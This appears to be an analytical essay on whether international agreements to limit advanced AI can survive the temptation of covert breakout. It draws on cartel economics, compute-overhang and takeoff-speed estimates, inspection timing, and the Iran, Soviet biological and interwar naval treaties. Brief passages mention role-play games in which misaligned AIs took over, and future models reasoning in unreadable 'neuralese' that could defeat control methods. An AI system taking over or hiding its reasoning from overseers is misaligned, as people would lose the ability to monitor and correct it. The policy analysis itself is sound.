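| Chance to repair the agreement | Usually good | None after a successful breakout |
| Legal position | Most countries ban it | States can make it public and binding |
| Worst result of a breakdown | Bankruptcy for some members | Catastrophe for everybody |

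A covert AI project takes nothing from other states until it succeeds, so they have no lost sales to warn them.

### Why patience stops helping

Patient firms keep a cartel going because cheating brings one good period followed by many bad ones. Suppose a firm earns 3 in the period it cheats, 1 per period in the cartel and 0.5 per period under normal competition. By the standard condition, the cartel holds if the discount factor δ is at least (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.5), or 0.8.

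The following derivation, which does not come from any published paper, changes one thing: a cheat that succeeds goes on earning the high payoff for ever. Let s be its chance of success. Success yields g in every period from then on, failure yields n, and keeping the agreement yields c. Keeping the agreement is worth c/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth

(sg + (1 − s)n)/(1 − δ).

Both totals have the same denominator, so δ cancels out. Cheating pays if

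sg + (1 − s)n > c, or s > (c − n)/(g − n).

With g = 3, c = 1 and n = 0.5, cheating is better than keeping the agreement whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, cheating is worth 1.125 a period, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. This is true whether a government plans a century ahead or only as far as the next election.

The derivation assumes that the outcome is settled at once and never changes, that the attempt costs nothing, and that governments care only about the average result. It also leaves out catastrophe for now.

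If an attempt to cheat lowers a state's payoff at first, patience makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a covert project reduces the state's payoff by 0.25 a year for five years, during which the state still receives the agreement's benefits. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the state can then expect 1.25 a year instead of 1. Giving up 0.25 a year for five years to gain an average of 0.25 a year for ever is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.87.

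Patience again helps sustain the agreement if dominance does not last. Aarne and Petrie assume the winner of a race gains a secure position. Suppose instead that a dominant state has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its lead, after which it gets 0.5 a year.

| Discount factor | Chance of success needed if dominance is permanent | Chance needed if it lasts 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
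| 0.80 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 20% | Cheating never pays |

A very patient government would not cheat to gain 20 years of dominance, even if it were certain to succeed, because it would care too much about the years that followed. So the usual remedy for cheating fails only to the extent that governments expect a breakout to end the competition more or less permanently.

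### Rivals that can be eliminated

Economists have studied this reversal in other conflicts. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models two rivals who can either share a prize in every period, paying for arms each time, or fight over it once. Fighting destroys part of one period's prize, but the winner then keeps everything and no longer needs arms. The more the rivals care about the future, the more likely they are to fight.

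McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points a round. If both chose to split the points, each received 20 a round after paying a fee of 30. If either chose to "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in any later round, while the loser lost 30 points and got nothing in later rounds.

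| Chance of another round | Average total from splitting | Average total from flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

Participants flipped significantly more often when there was a 50 or 75 per cent chance of another round than when there was none. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found the opposite in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same three probabilities, where a higher chance of another round significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour.

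The result depends on the fee for keeping the peace. Without the fee, splitting would always have been the better choice, because flipping destroys points and gains nothing on average. In an AI agreement, the equivalent of the fee is what members spend on inspections and on staying ready to race, plus the AI they give up. The greater this burden, the more vulnerable the agreement is to a member that wants to end the rivalry for good. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds that conflict also becomes more wasteful when resources could grow faster, and many people expect advanced AI to speed up that growth.

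The closest parallel in the economics of cartels is the model in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016), in which firms can go bankrupt. The model assumes that each firm's financial strength rises and falls, that a long price war can ruin any of them, and that no new firms enter. Under these conditions, very patient firms cannot collude. They start a price war almost at once and continue it until at most one firm is left.

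Suppose two firms could share a monopoly profit of 100 a year, and whichever is currently stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war. A patient firm hardly minds the losses during the war, so the stronger firm will not accept much less than 70 a year to avoid one. The weaker firm might promise that much, but their positions will eventually reverse, and it will then want 70 for itself. The firm that is ahead today can foresee this, so it starts a price war while it has the advantage.

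Wiseman's historical examples include a price war between steamboat companies in the 1820s. Cornelius Vanderbilt's well-financed Union Line at one point carried passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan for free and gave them dinner. Its much poorer rival collapsed.

Wiseman extends the result to other games that a player can end, and suggests applying the model to wars between countries. Patient players will end such a game almost immediately if the amounts each could secure by ending it at their own best moment add up to more than they can share by continuing. In the example with g = 3, two members of an AI agreement share 2 a year. If each expects that at some point it will have a 40 per cent chance of a successful breakout, each could secure an average of 1.5 a year, or 3 in total. The agreement could then fail long before AI approached decisive capability, because the state with the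 better chance now would not want to wait until its rival had the better chance.

That conclusion holds only if both states get a good opportunity fairly soon, relative to how far ahead they look. If inspections keep the chance of a successful breakout low for both states, those opportunities never come. The argument also fails if sharing is valuable enough. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell different products and together can earn twice as much as either could alone, so neither would gain by eliminating the other. Likewise, a state that valued the agreement as much as dominance would have no reason to seek dominance.

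An agreement is especially at risk when one member falls far behind. In the model in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, collusion becomes hard to sustain when one firm fails to keep up with its competitors' advances, because the others are tempted to cut prices and drive it out. The leader in an AI agreement might similarly see a laggard as a rival it could easily eliminate.

### Whether a last stage dooms the agreement

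If AI is going to reach decisive capability, there should be a last point at which members can still choose between keeping the agreement and breaking out. Reasoning back from that last decision to the present, which is called *backward induction*, can seem to show that the agreement must fail from the start, like a cartel with a known end date. Both members would cheat at the last point, so neither would have a reason to hold back before it.

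The reasoning is valid if cheating is the only stable outcome of the last stage, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, so the members can agree to cooperate in the last stage if everybody has behaved well and to race if somebody has cheated. Both plans are credible, because each member does best to follow whichever one it expects the others to follow.

Aarne and Petrie's payoffs can illustrate this. With V(1 − p) = 1.35 and a 65 per cent chance that the first defector wins, keeping the agreement at the last stage is worth 1 if the other member also keeps it, while breaking it is worth 0.88. If both race, each expects 0.675. A member that provokes a race at the last stage therefore loses 0.325, so the threat of that race deters any earlier violation that would gain it less. If the first defector's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, breaking the agreement at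 the last stage is worth 1.08. Both members will then race whatever happened earlier, so the threat no longer deters earlier violations and the agreement unravels.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove more generally that in a long enough game with a fixed end, the players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. The main requirement is that each round's game has at least two equilibria that differ in value for every player.

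Cooperation can fail even when the game has no fixed end. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a prisoner's dilemma that might continue forever, although the chance of another round falls from nearly 100 per cent towards 50. Each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets x and the other loses 3. Late in the game, continued cooperation is worth slightly more than 4 in total to each player. If x is 4, cheating is never worthwhile, and the players can cooperate throughout. If x is 5, cheating eventually becomes worthwhile, and the players never cooperate, even in the early rounds when another round is almost certain.

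An AI agreement near decisive capability might resemble this game, since its members could become steadily less confident that it would survive another year. Whether it collapses would then depend on how the gain from cheating compares with the value of the cooperation that remains. In the example, it makes no difference whether the players know exactly when the last stage will come.

The threat to race at the end is weakened by the harm it would do to the state that carries it out. After a minor violation, both members would do better to forgive it and cooperate at the last stage, where each would get 1 instead of 0.675. A member that expects forgiveness has no reason to comply. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, show that the possibility of such forgiveness can undermine the equilibria their earlier theorem relies on. Like any punishment, the threat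 also can't be used against a project that stays hidden.

### Lowering the limit when temptation peaks

The approach to decisive capability resembles a boom in a cartel's market. A cartel can survive a boom by lowering its price until cheating is no longer profitable. Similarly, the parties to an AI agreement can lower the cap on capability, which leaves a covert project further from decisive capability.

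In the example with a threshold of 0.2, members need to keep any covert project's chance of success below 20 per cent. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that inspectors have roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding a project each month, and that a discovered project fails. The limit then has to be low enough that a covert project starting from it would need at least 16 months to reach decisive capability. If the inspectors' monthly chance doubled to about 20 per cent, eight months would be enough.

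The comparison fails in two ways. First, a cartel can return to its old price after a boom, but AI that is close to decisive capability stays close. The members would have to keep the limit low until something else changed, such as the quality of inspections or the safety of the technology. Second, better algorithms could bring AI closer to decisive capability even if the limit did not change.

A lower price also protects a cartel only because the cheat's gain is temporary. Wiseman finds that when firms can eliminate one another, very patient firms can no longer save their cartel by cutting the price in booms. A cheat could then win the whole future market, so today's price has little effect on what it stands to gain. Similarly, a lower capability limit helps only if it reduces the chance of a successful breakout. If it merely makes permitted AI less useful, it lowers c and makes cheating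 more attractive.

### What states can do that cartels cannot

Cartels have to hide from the law. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) includes the case of a group of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for a long-running cartel. Price-fixing firms can't openly hire inspectors, and any employee who knows about the agreement can expose it.

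States could publish an AI agreement, write inspections into it and decide in advance how to respond to violations. They could also adopt tools that governments use against cartels, such as rewards for informers and fines. Informers help governments break up price-fixing cartels, but here they would help preserve the agreement by reporting covert AI projects. But no court has authority over the great powers, so enforcement would still depend on the other members being willing and able to act.

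In a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspecting how a state uses AI could reveal military and industrial secrets, because the same systems serve both civilian and military purposes. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect states to reject inspections of general-purpose AI models. Counting chips or measuring power use would reveal less than reading code and training data, but would leave more room for cheating.

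The larger difference is that racing might destroy everybody. The worst outcome for a firm in a price war is bankruptcy, and the winner survives. In an AI race, even the state that is ahead could lose control of its system. If p is again the chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0 for ever, cheating pays only if

(1 − p)(sg + (1 − s)n) > c.

With the same payoffs as before, the required chance of success rises from 20 per cent to 24 per cent at p = 0.1, 37 per cent at p = 0.3 and 60 per cent at p = 0.5. If p is above two-thirds, even certain success does not make cheating worthwhile. Patience makes no difference either, because catastrophe is as permanent as dominance. Success might let a cheat escape sanctions, but not this penalty, because the danger comes from its own project.

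### The "AI cartel" proposal

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The cartel would not be a monopoly on developing AI, and its members could go on competing to build better systems of both kinds.

The cartel might require military systems to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinctive hardware or explain their decisions in a form that people can check. Members would audit one another and share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the rules. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear technology exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. They think that AI is too widespread for a single dominant state to enforce such rules, and that two leading powers would also be too few.

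Companies would join for commercial reasons, because governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from firms outside the cartel. American chemical companies faced a similar choice over the Chemical Weapons Convention, when they stood to lose $600 million a year if they were excluded from regulated markets.

Vaynman and Volpe's cartel is designed for a world in which no member could win outright by cheating. A footnote in their chapter lists the conditions under which members would keep to its rules. Any secret advantage has to be short-lived and limited in size, and the first state to build AGI must not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. If these assumptions changed significantly, they write, the incentive to cheat might be too high for anybody to cooperate in the first place. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same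 time, and breakthroughs to be fairly visible because private companies make most of them.

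## Takeoff speed and fragility

The members of an agreement can decide how fast AI improves while they keep it. They have much less control over how fast it would improve if one of them broke out, because that depends on the chips, algorithms and AI systems that already exist. The two speeds can move in opposite directions. For example, if governments halted AI research but chip factories kept running, progress would stop, yet a breakout would become quicker every year.

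The speed of a breakout matters more for stability, because it determines how long a cheater has to stay hidden. A faster breakout makes a negotiated monopoly more fragile, unless inspectors also get faster or governments come to fear an intelligence explosion enough not to start one. Slow progress under the agreement offers no protection by itself, and it can prolong the dangerous period.

### A build-up of unused compute

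Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026). He compares the plan to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but companies keep building data centres. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, roughly 100-fold in total, and then roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

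The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The 100-fold rise by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5²), and the 10,000-fold rise by 2040 about 625 times faster (5⁴). An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Kokotajlo's own example, in which a year's work might take a month by 2033, has a smaller speed-up but the same problem.

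Unused algorithms accumulate as well. Under Plan A, the members' Consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A defector could start with many banned algorithms without having to invent them. If they helped as much as another tenfold increase in compute, the two-week explosion of 2033 would take less than three days.

The number of projects capable of an explosion also grows, because the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable project has a 1 per cent chance each year of secretly attempting an explosion. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is 2 per cent with two projects and 26 per cent with 30. Real projects would not be independent, since a government can restrain all its companies at once. But governments would also react to the possibility of an attempt. In the earlier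 model of mutual suspicion, if the first defector had a 70 per cent chance of winning, a state did better to cheat once it believed there was at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival was cheating.

These estimates depend on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Under the square-root rule used earlier for covert projects, research becomes about 3.2 times faster with each tenfold increase in compute. The table compares that rule with the AI Futures Project's estimate and with a weaker response. The last column applies each assumption to the covert project in Plan A's scenario, where the project has 1/200 of the compute used in open research.

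| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A one-year explosion, with 2033 compute | The same, with 2040 compute | Time the covert project needs for a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days | 5 years |
| 3.2 times (square-root rule) | 37 days | 4 days | 14 years |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours | 41 years |

If research depends heavily on compute, the main threat comes from declared data centres. A hidden project would need decades, but a state that fooled inspectors at its own large sites could finish in days. If research depends less on compute, hidden projects are more dangerous and declared sites less so.

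Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a tiny covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main projects to be able to do it in a few months at most. By the square-root rule, they would need about seven weeks. He concluded that AI is easier to govern if takeoff is slow and limited by compute, and that people who think covert projects are very dangerous should be even more alarmed by today's unrestricted race.

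### How quickly inspectors would have to notice

In the earlier detection example, a contented government would keep the agreement as long as the first defector's chance of winning was no higher than 0.74. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, the average time to discovery can be at most about 1.37 times the length of the breakout for the agreement to hold. The table applies this limit to Davidson's figures.

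| Starting date | Length of explosion | Longest average time to discovery | Chance of discovery needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 16 months | 0.2% |
| 2033 | 15 days | 20 days | 5% |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 19 hours | 71% |

Even if the average time to discovery is longer than the explosion, inspectors can still catch some projects before they finish, because some discoveries come early. At these rates, they would catch about 52 per cent.

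Ordinary inspections might be enough for the first row. For the second, an average of 20 days would not help if auditors came on a fixed date once a month, because a cheat could start as soon as they left and finish before they returned. Kokotajlo gave this as one reason for publishing logs of data-centre research in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments can read them. Some of his co-authors thought more normal auditing would probably be enough.

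Members also need time to agree on what they have seen and act on it. If that takes a week in 2033, they have to notice the project within its first week or so, and the longest acceptable average detection time falls from 20 days to about 10. In 2040, a reaction time of more than 14 hours would be too long, however good the monitoring was. AI might speed up the inspectors' work, but a defector could set millions of expert-level AIs to finding holes in the monitoring.

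### More chips or better algorithms

The AI Futures Project knew about the overhang, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which is supposed to return the world to roughly the compute it had before the deal. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that they might not, and that an intelligence explosion could then go much faster than if there had been no deal.

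He thinks this would mainly happen when the danger seemed modest. In his example, a new American president favours AI, and companies present a plausible case that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo argues the world would still be better off for having had several years of slower progress. But this defence assumes that governments judge the danger roughly correctly, and he says his greatest concern is regulators approving something that is in fact very dangerous.

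Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, a defector would first have to build the extra chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors would rather make such a large investment in stages. This protection could weaken if robots took over construction, since Davidson expects that billions of them could quickly build chip factories and data centres.

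Kokotajlo called the alternative very reasonable and said he would be happy with it. He still prefers to add chips, partly because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, which might defeat the methods researchers use to keep AI under control. He thinks a larger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier than the original.

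Extra compute could also make up for the inefficiency of safer AI designs. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Future models might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, because it is more efficient. If readable reasoning needed ten times the compute, a world still building data centres could make up the difference in a year or two, while a world that had stopped would have to accept AI work at a tenth of the speed.

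In the Forethought essay, Davidson agrees that readable reasoning is a major advantage of adding chips. But he thinks researchers will have to make neuralese safe eventually, and could do so with help from weaker models whose reasoning they can still read. He also accepts that better algorithms would leak to covert projects, but thinks members could partly prevent this by tightening security and favouring methods that need a lot of compute. He remains unsure which approach is safer.

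He argues for starting with better algorithms because it keeps more options open. If the algorithms proved too dangerous, governments could switch to building data centres. But if they built the data centres first and then found they couldn't monitor them well enough, they would have to scrap some of the most valuable property in the world. Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion. Chips are easier to destroy than ideas, so the disagreement is largely about whether governments would be willing to destroy the chips.

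In an online discussion of Plan A, one reader preferred a version that limited compute but let algorithms improve, and guessed that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A ban on new chips would still not entirely remove the overhang, because members could switch existing chips from other work to AI research.

Even a modest limit on research creates some overhang. Dean and Larsen estimate that an intelligence explosion would come a year later if, from January 2027, AI companies used no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent before the limit. If it later abandoned the limit, it could immediately put more than four times as much compute into this research. By the fivefold rule, an explosion would then go nearly three times as fast.

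### When speed is a deterrent

A faster intelligence explosion would give researchers less time to notice problems. Kokotajlo expects they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to restart training with a different design. He thinks even three months would be far too short for the whole process. A state that tried to complete it in two weeks might therefore face a much higher chance of catastrophe.

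In Aarne and Petrie's model, this could keep the agreement stable. If inspectors take 16 months on average to find a covert project and never get faster, shortening an explosion from a year to two weeks raises the first defector's chance of winning from 0.74 to 0.99. With V = 1.5, cheating would then be worthwhile unless governments put the chance of catastrophe above 32 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before. If they put it above one-third, even a state certain to win would do better to keep the agreement.

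So a limited increase in fear can offset a faster breakout, but the potential defector itself must feel that fear. A government that trusted its scientists, or had just read an encouraging safety report, might still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. At V = 3, the required chance would be two-thirds instead of one-third.

A defector could also go more slowly than its chips allowed. If it spread the two-week explosion over three months, it would have about six times as long for safety work, and its chance of winning against the same slow inspectors would still be 0.92. The danger of rushing therefore deters cheating best when inspectors are quick enough to force a defector to hurry.

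### The price of a slow approach

A slow approach to superintelligence gives members more time to improve inspections, repair mistakes and work out how to control advanced AI, but they also have to resist the temptation to cheat for longer. In the earlier illustration, cheating became worthwhile once the remaining work would take about 7.3 months at the full speed of an open race. If an agreement slowed progress tenfold, roughly as in Plan A's scenario, that work would take about six years.

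Better inspections could shorten this period; doubling the detection rate, for example, would cut it to about three years. A slower approach to decisive capability therefore helps only if members use the time well, but the compute they build in the meantime reduces the time a breakout takes.

Governments also change. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the support of a major member, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years but only a 57 per cent chance of lasting 11. An agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

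The AI Futures Project has seen this kind of failure in role-playing exercises. About ten of its roughly 100 games started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others. But Kokotajlo recalled roughly two in which the players limited compute without making research transparent, and learned little about safety over several years. A new administration then removed the limits, AI advanced very quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Davidson worries about this same sequence of events, though two games are weak evidence of how likely it is.

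A complete halt could keep AI well away from decisive capability, but Plan A rejects it, partly out of doubt that it would last, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo adds that members who keep developing AI can adjust their speed to stay ahead of any covert project, though going too fast would also speed up a project that copied their work.

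### Whether an explosion would be fast

All this matters much less if AI cannot improve itself very quickly. The author Ramez Naam, whose objections Mowshowitz discusses, thinks an explosion driven by software alone is improbable because of steeply diminishing returns. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress would slow even as the number of AI researchers grew. Mowshowitz replies that plenty of good models allow such an explosion, and that the takeoff in Plan A doesn't come from software alone.

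Models of the explosion often represent this disagreement as a number, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, better algorithms add enough research effort to make progress accelerate. If r is below 1, progress slows unless something else, such as more compute, keeps it going.

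Past data may overstate r, because many new methods help much more in larger models and developers have been training larger models every year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Some of these methods barely help small models, or even make them worse. A developer with a fixed number of chips might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the historical trend suggests.

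Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is probably small, because companies seem to compare models trained only a short time apart. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model. With the old algorithms, matching the 2026 model would have taken about 3.3 times the compute the company used for it. If the company tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain would be 2.5 times. Using this smaller figure lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 for r would stay above the threshold of 1, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall below it, so even a fairly small correction could change the conclusion if r is close to 1.

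*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a stronger link to compute into its model, which forecasts the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It assumes that investment in compute also drives better algorithms, which rules out an explosion from software alone. Because this result follows from an assumption, the forecasts aren't independent evidence against such an explosion.

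Bottlenecks of this kind do not necessarily make Plan A safer, because the plan adds so much compute. In the Forethought essay, Davidson considers a world in which a lack of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. Adding 10,000 times more chips could make an explosion possible and greatly increase that risk. But if an explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could add little to the risk. Algorithms that work only at large scale similarly make an explosion harder on a fixed stock of chips, but more powerful after a long build-up.

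More compute also cannot shorten every step. One reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that if an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week however many chips they own. If a one-year explosion included seven days of such waiting, it would take about 21 days in 2033 instead of 15, and about seven and a half days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. The longest acceptable average time to discovery in 2040 would rise from 19 hours to about 10 days. Davidson's estimate of under a day for 2040 is therefore much less secure than his estimate of two weeks for 2033.

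One delay of this kind is the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added this step to their forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. They still expect AI to take over programming at the leading companies fairly soon. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made those companies' programmers about twice as fast, and that the gain was doubling every five months. At that rate, AI would make them 20 times as fast by May 2028. He expects that at about that level, a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding. The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times in an April survey.

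Faster programming does not speed up research by the same amount. Lifland and colleagues also cite a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another Plan A author, that AI had sped up AI research staff as a whole about 1.7 times. Estimates like these help show when AI could start an explosion. The length of a breakout in 2033 would depend instead on how much faster the same research went with 100 times the compute.

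## The record of arms agreements

Arms treaties resemble a negotiated AI monopoly more closely than cartels do. Their members are states, no court has power over them, and a violator can hide what it is building. If a larger gain makes cheating more tempting, states should have cheated more as the forbidden weapons became more useful.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude that arms control succeeds mostly with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, which only pariah states still use. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible, but the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective politically. This pattern suggests that governments avoid giving up decisive weapons, but it leaves open whether a state that has already signed an agreement becomes more likely to cheat as the potential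 gain grows.

Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. A member of such an agreement can cheat safely even for a small gain, so a violation is poor evidence that the gain was large.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

In nuclear policy, *breakout time* is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It excludes building the bomb, which would take longer. The usual standard for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed.

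In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for power-station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium, down from about 10 tonnes.

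A standard enrichment calculation roughly reproduces the official estimates. The table assumes that each centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units (the usual measure of enrichment effort) a year and that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. About 10,000 centrifuges were enriching uranium before the deal.

| Starting material | Separative work for one bomb | Time with 10,000 centrifuges | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
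|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 units | 7 months | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 1,920 units | 2.6 months | 5 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 126 units | 5 days | 10 days |

Before the deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium, so it could have started from the second row. The deal let it keep only 300 kilograms, just over a quarter of what one bomb required. It would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, which brings the total time to about a year.

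Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60 per cent takes 98 per cent. An agreement that permitted AI development to just below decisive capability would likewise leave a defector with little work to do.

Official breakout estimates covered only the plants that inspectors knew about. Iran had secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which outsiders exposed in 2002 and 2009. Under the deal, inspectors therefore monitored uranium mines, uranium mills and centrifuge production as well, so that Iran could not easily supply a hidden plant.

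The year of warning was temporary. The main limit on centrifuges would lapse after ten years, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile after 15. In April 2015 President Obama told NPR that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15. The temptation to defect should have been greatest then, but the deal did not last long enough to test this. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the limits took effect, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them. One of his complaints was that Iran could comply fully and still end up on the verge of a bomb.

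Iran began openly exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran could produce enough fissile material for a weapon in one or two weeks. Yet it did not do so, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that Israeli and American efforts to destroy the facilities and make Iran negotiate away its programme have not so far succeeded.

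Iran's short breakout time did not lead to a breakout, and it may have done more to alarm Iran's enemies than to tempt Iran. However, one bomb would not have protected Iran from punishment, whereas decisive AI might protect its owner. The nuclear deal failed for political reasons, when the United States left an agreement that inspectors said was working.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

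The Soviet Union is a much clearer case of secret defection. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and signed it, but at about the same time it secretly expanded its existing weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly worked on medicines and vaccines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

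In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but had no right to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to reveal the scale of the programme, did not defect to Britain until 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

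Biopreparat stayed secret from 1974 to 1989, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on insiders to expose a covert AI project. At the 15 per cent yearly chance of detection used earlier for a 14-year project, Biopreparat would have had about a 9 per cent chance of staying secret that long, so its real yearly risk of exposure was probably much lower. But the Soviet Union was a closed country that admitted no inspectors, and an AI agreement with inspections should make a covert project easier to detect.

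The military benefit explains part of the Soviet decision to cheat. Genetic engineering was new in the early 1970s, and scientists such as the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that it could produce better weapons. But the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons would not have let it dominate other countries. It also cheated from the start, not after years of growing temptation. The absence of inspectors seems a better explanation, because it made cheating low-risk and left Soviet suspicions of other countries unchecked. Some Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly continued its own programme after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and there were no inspectors to show them that they were wrong.

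### The interwar naval treaties

In Washington in 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, which are harder to hide than biological weapons. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan also limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

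The interwar naval treaties did not provide for inspections, and some navies cheated on weight. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton cruiser limit by well over 1,000 tons, and several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. The extra weight allowed thicker armour or more guns, but not enough to decide a war. A navy could disguise a battleship's size, but it would have struggled to hide the ship itself during the three or four years it took to build.

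Japan ended the system openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. Its admirals resented their smaller allowance, and its army had already seized Manchuria. In March 1934 Congress had also authorised enough ships to bring the US Navy up to its treaty limits, which it had not previously reached. Japan could therefore expect to become relatively weaker if everyone kept the agreement.

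The Japanese navy secretly began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934. At about 64,000 tons, the ship was nearly twice the permitted size, but the navy did not start building it until November 1937, by which time no limit applied.

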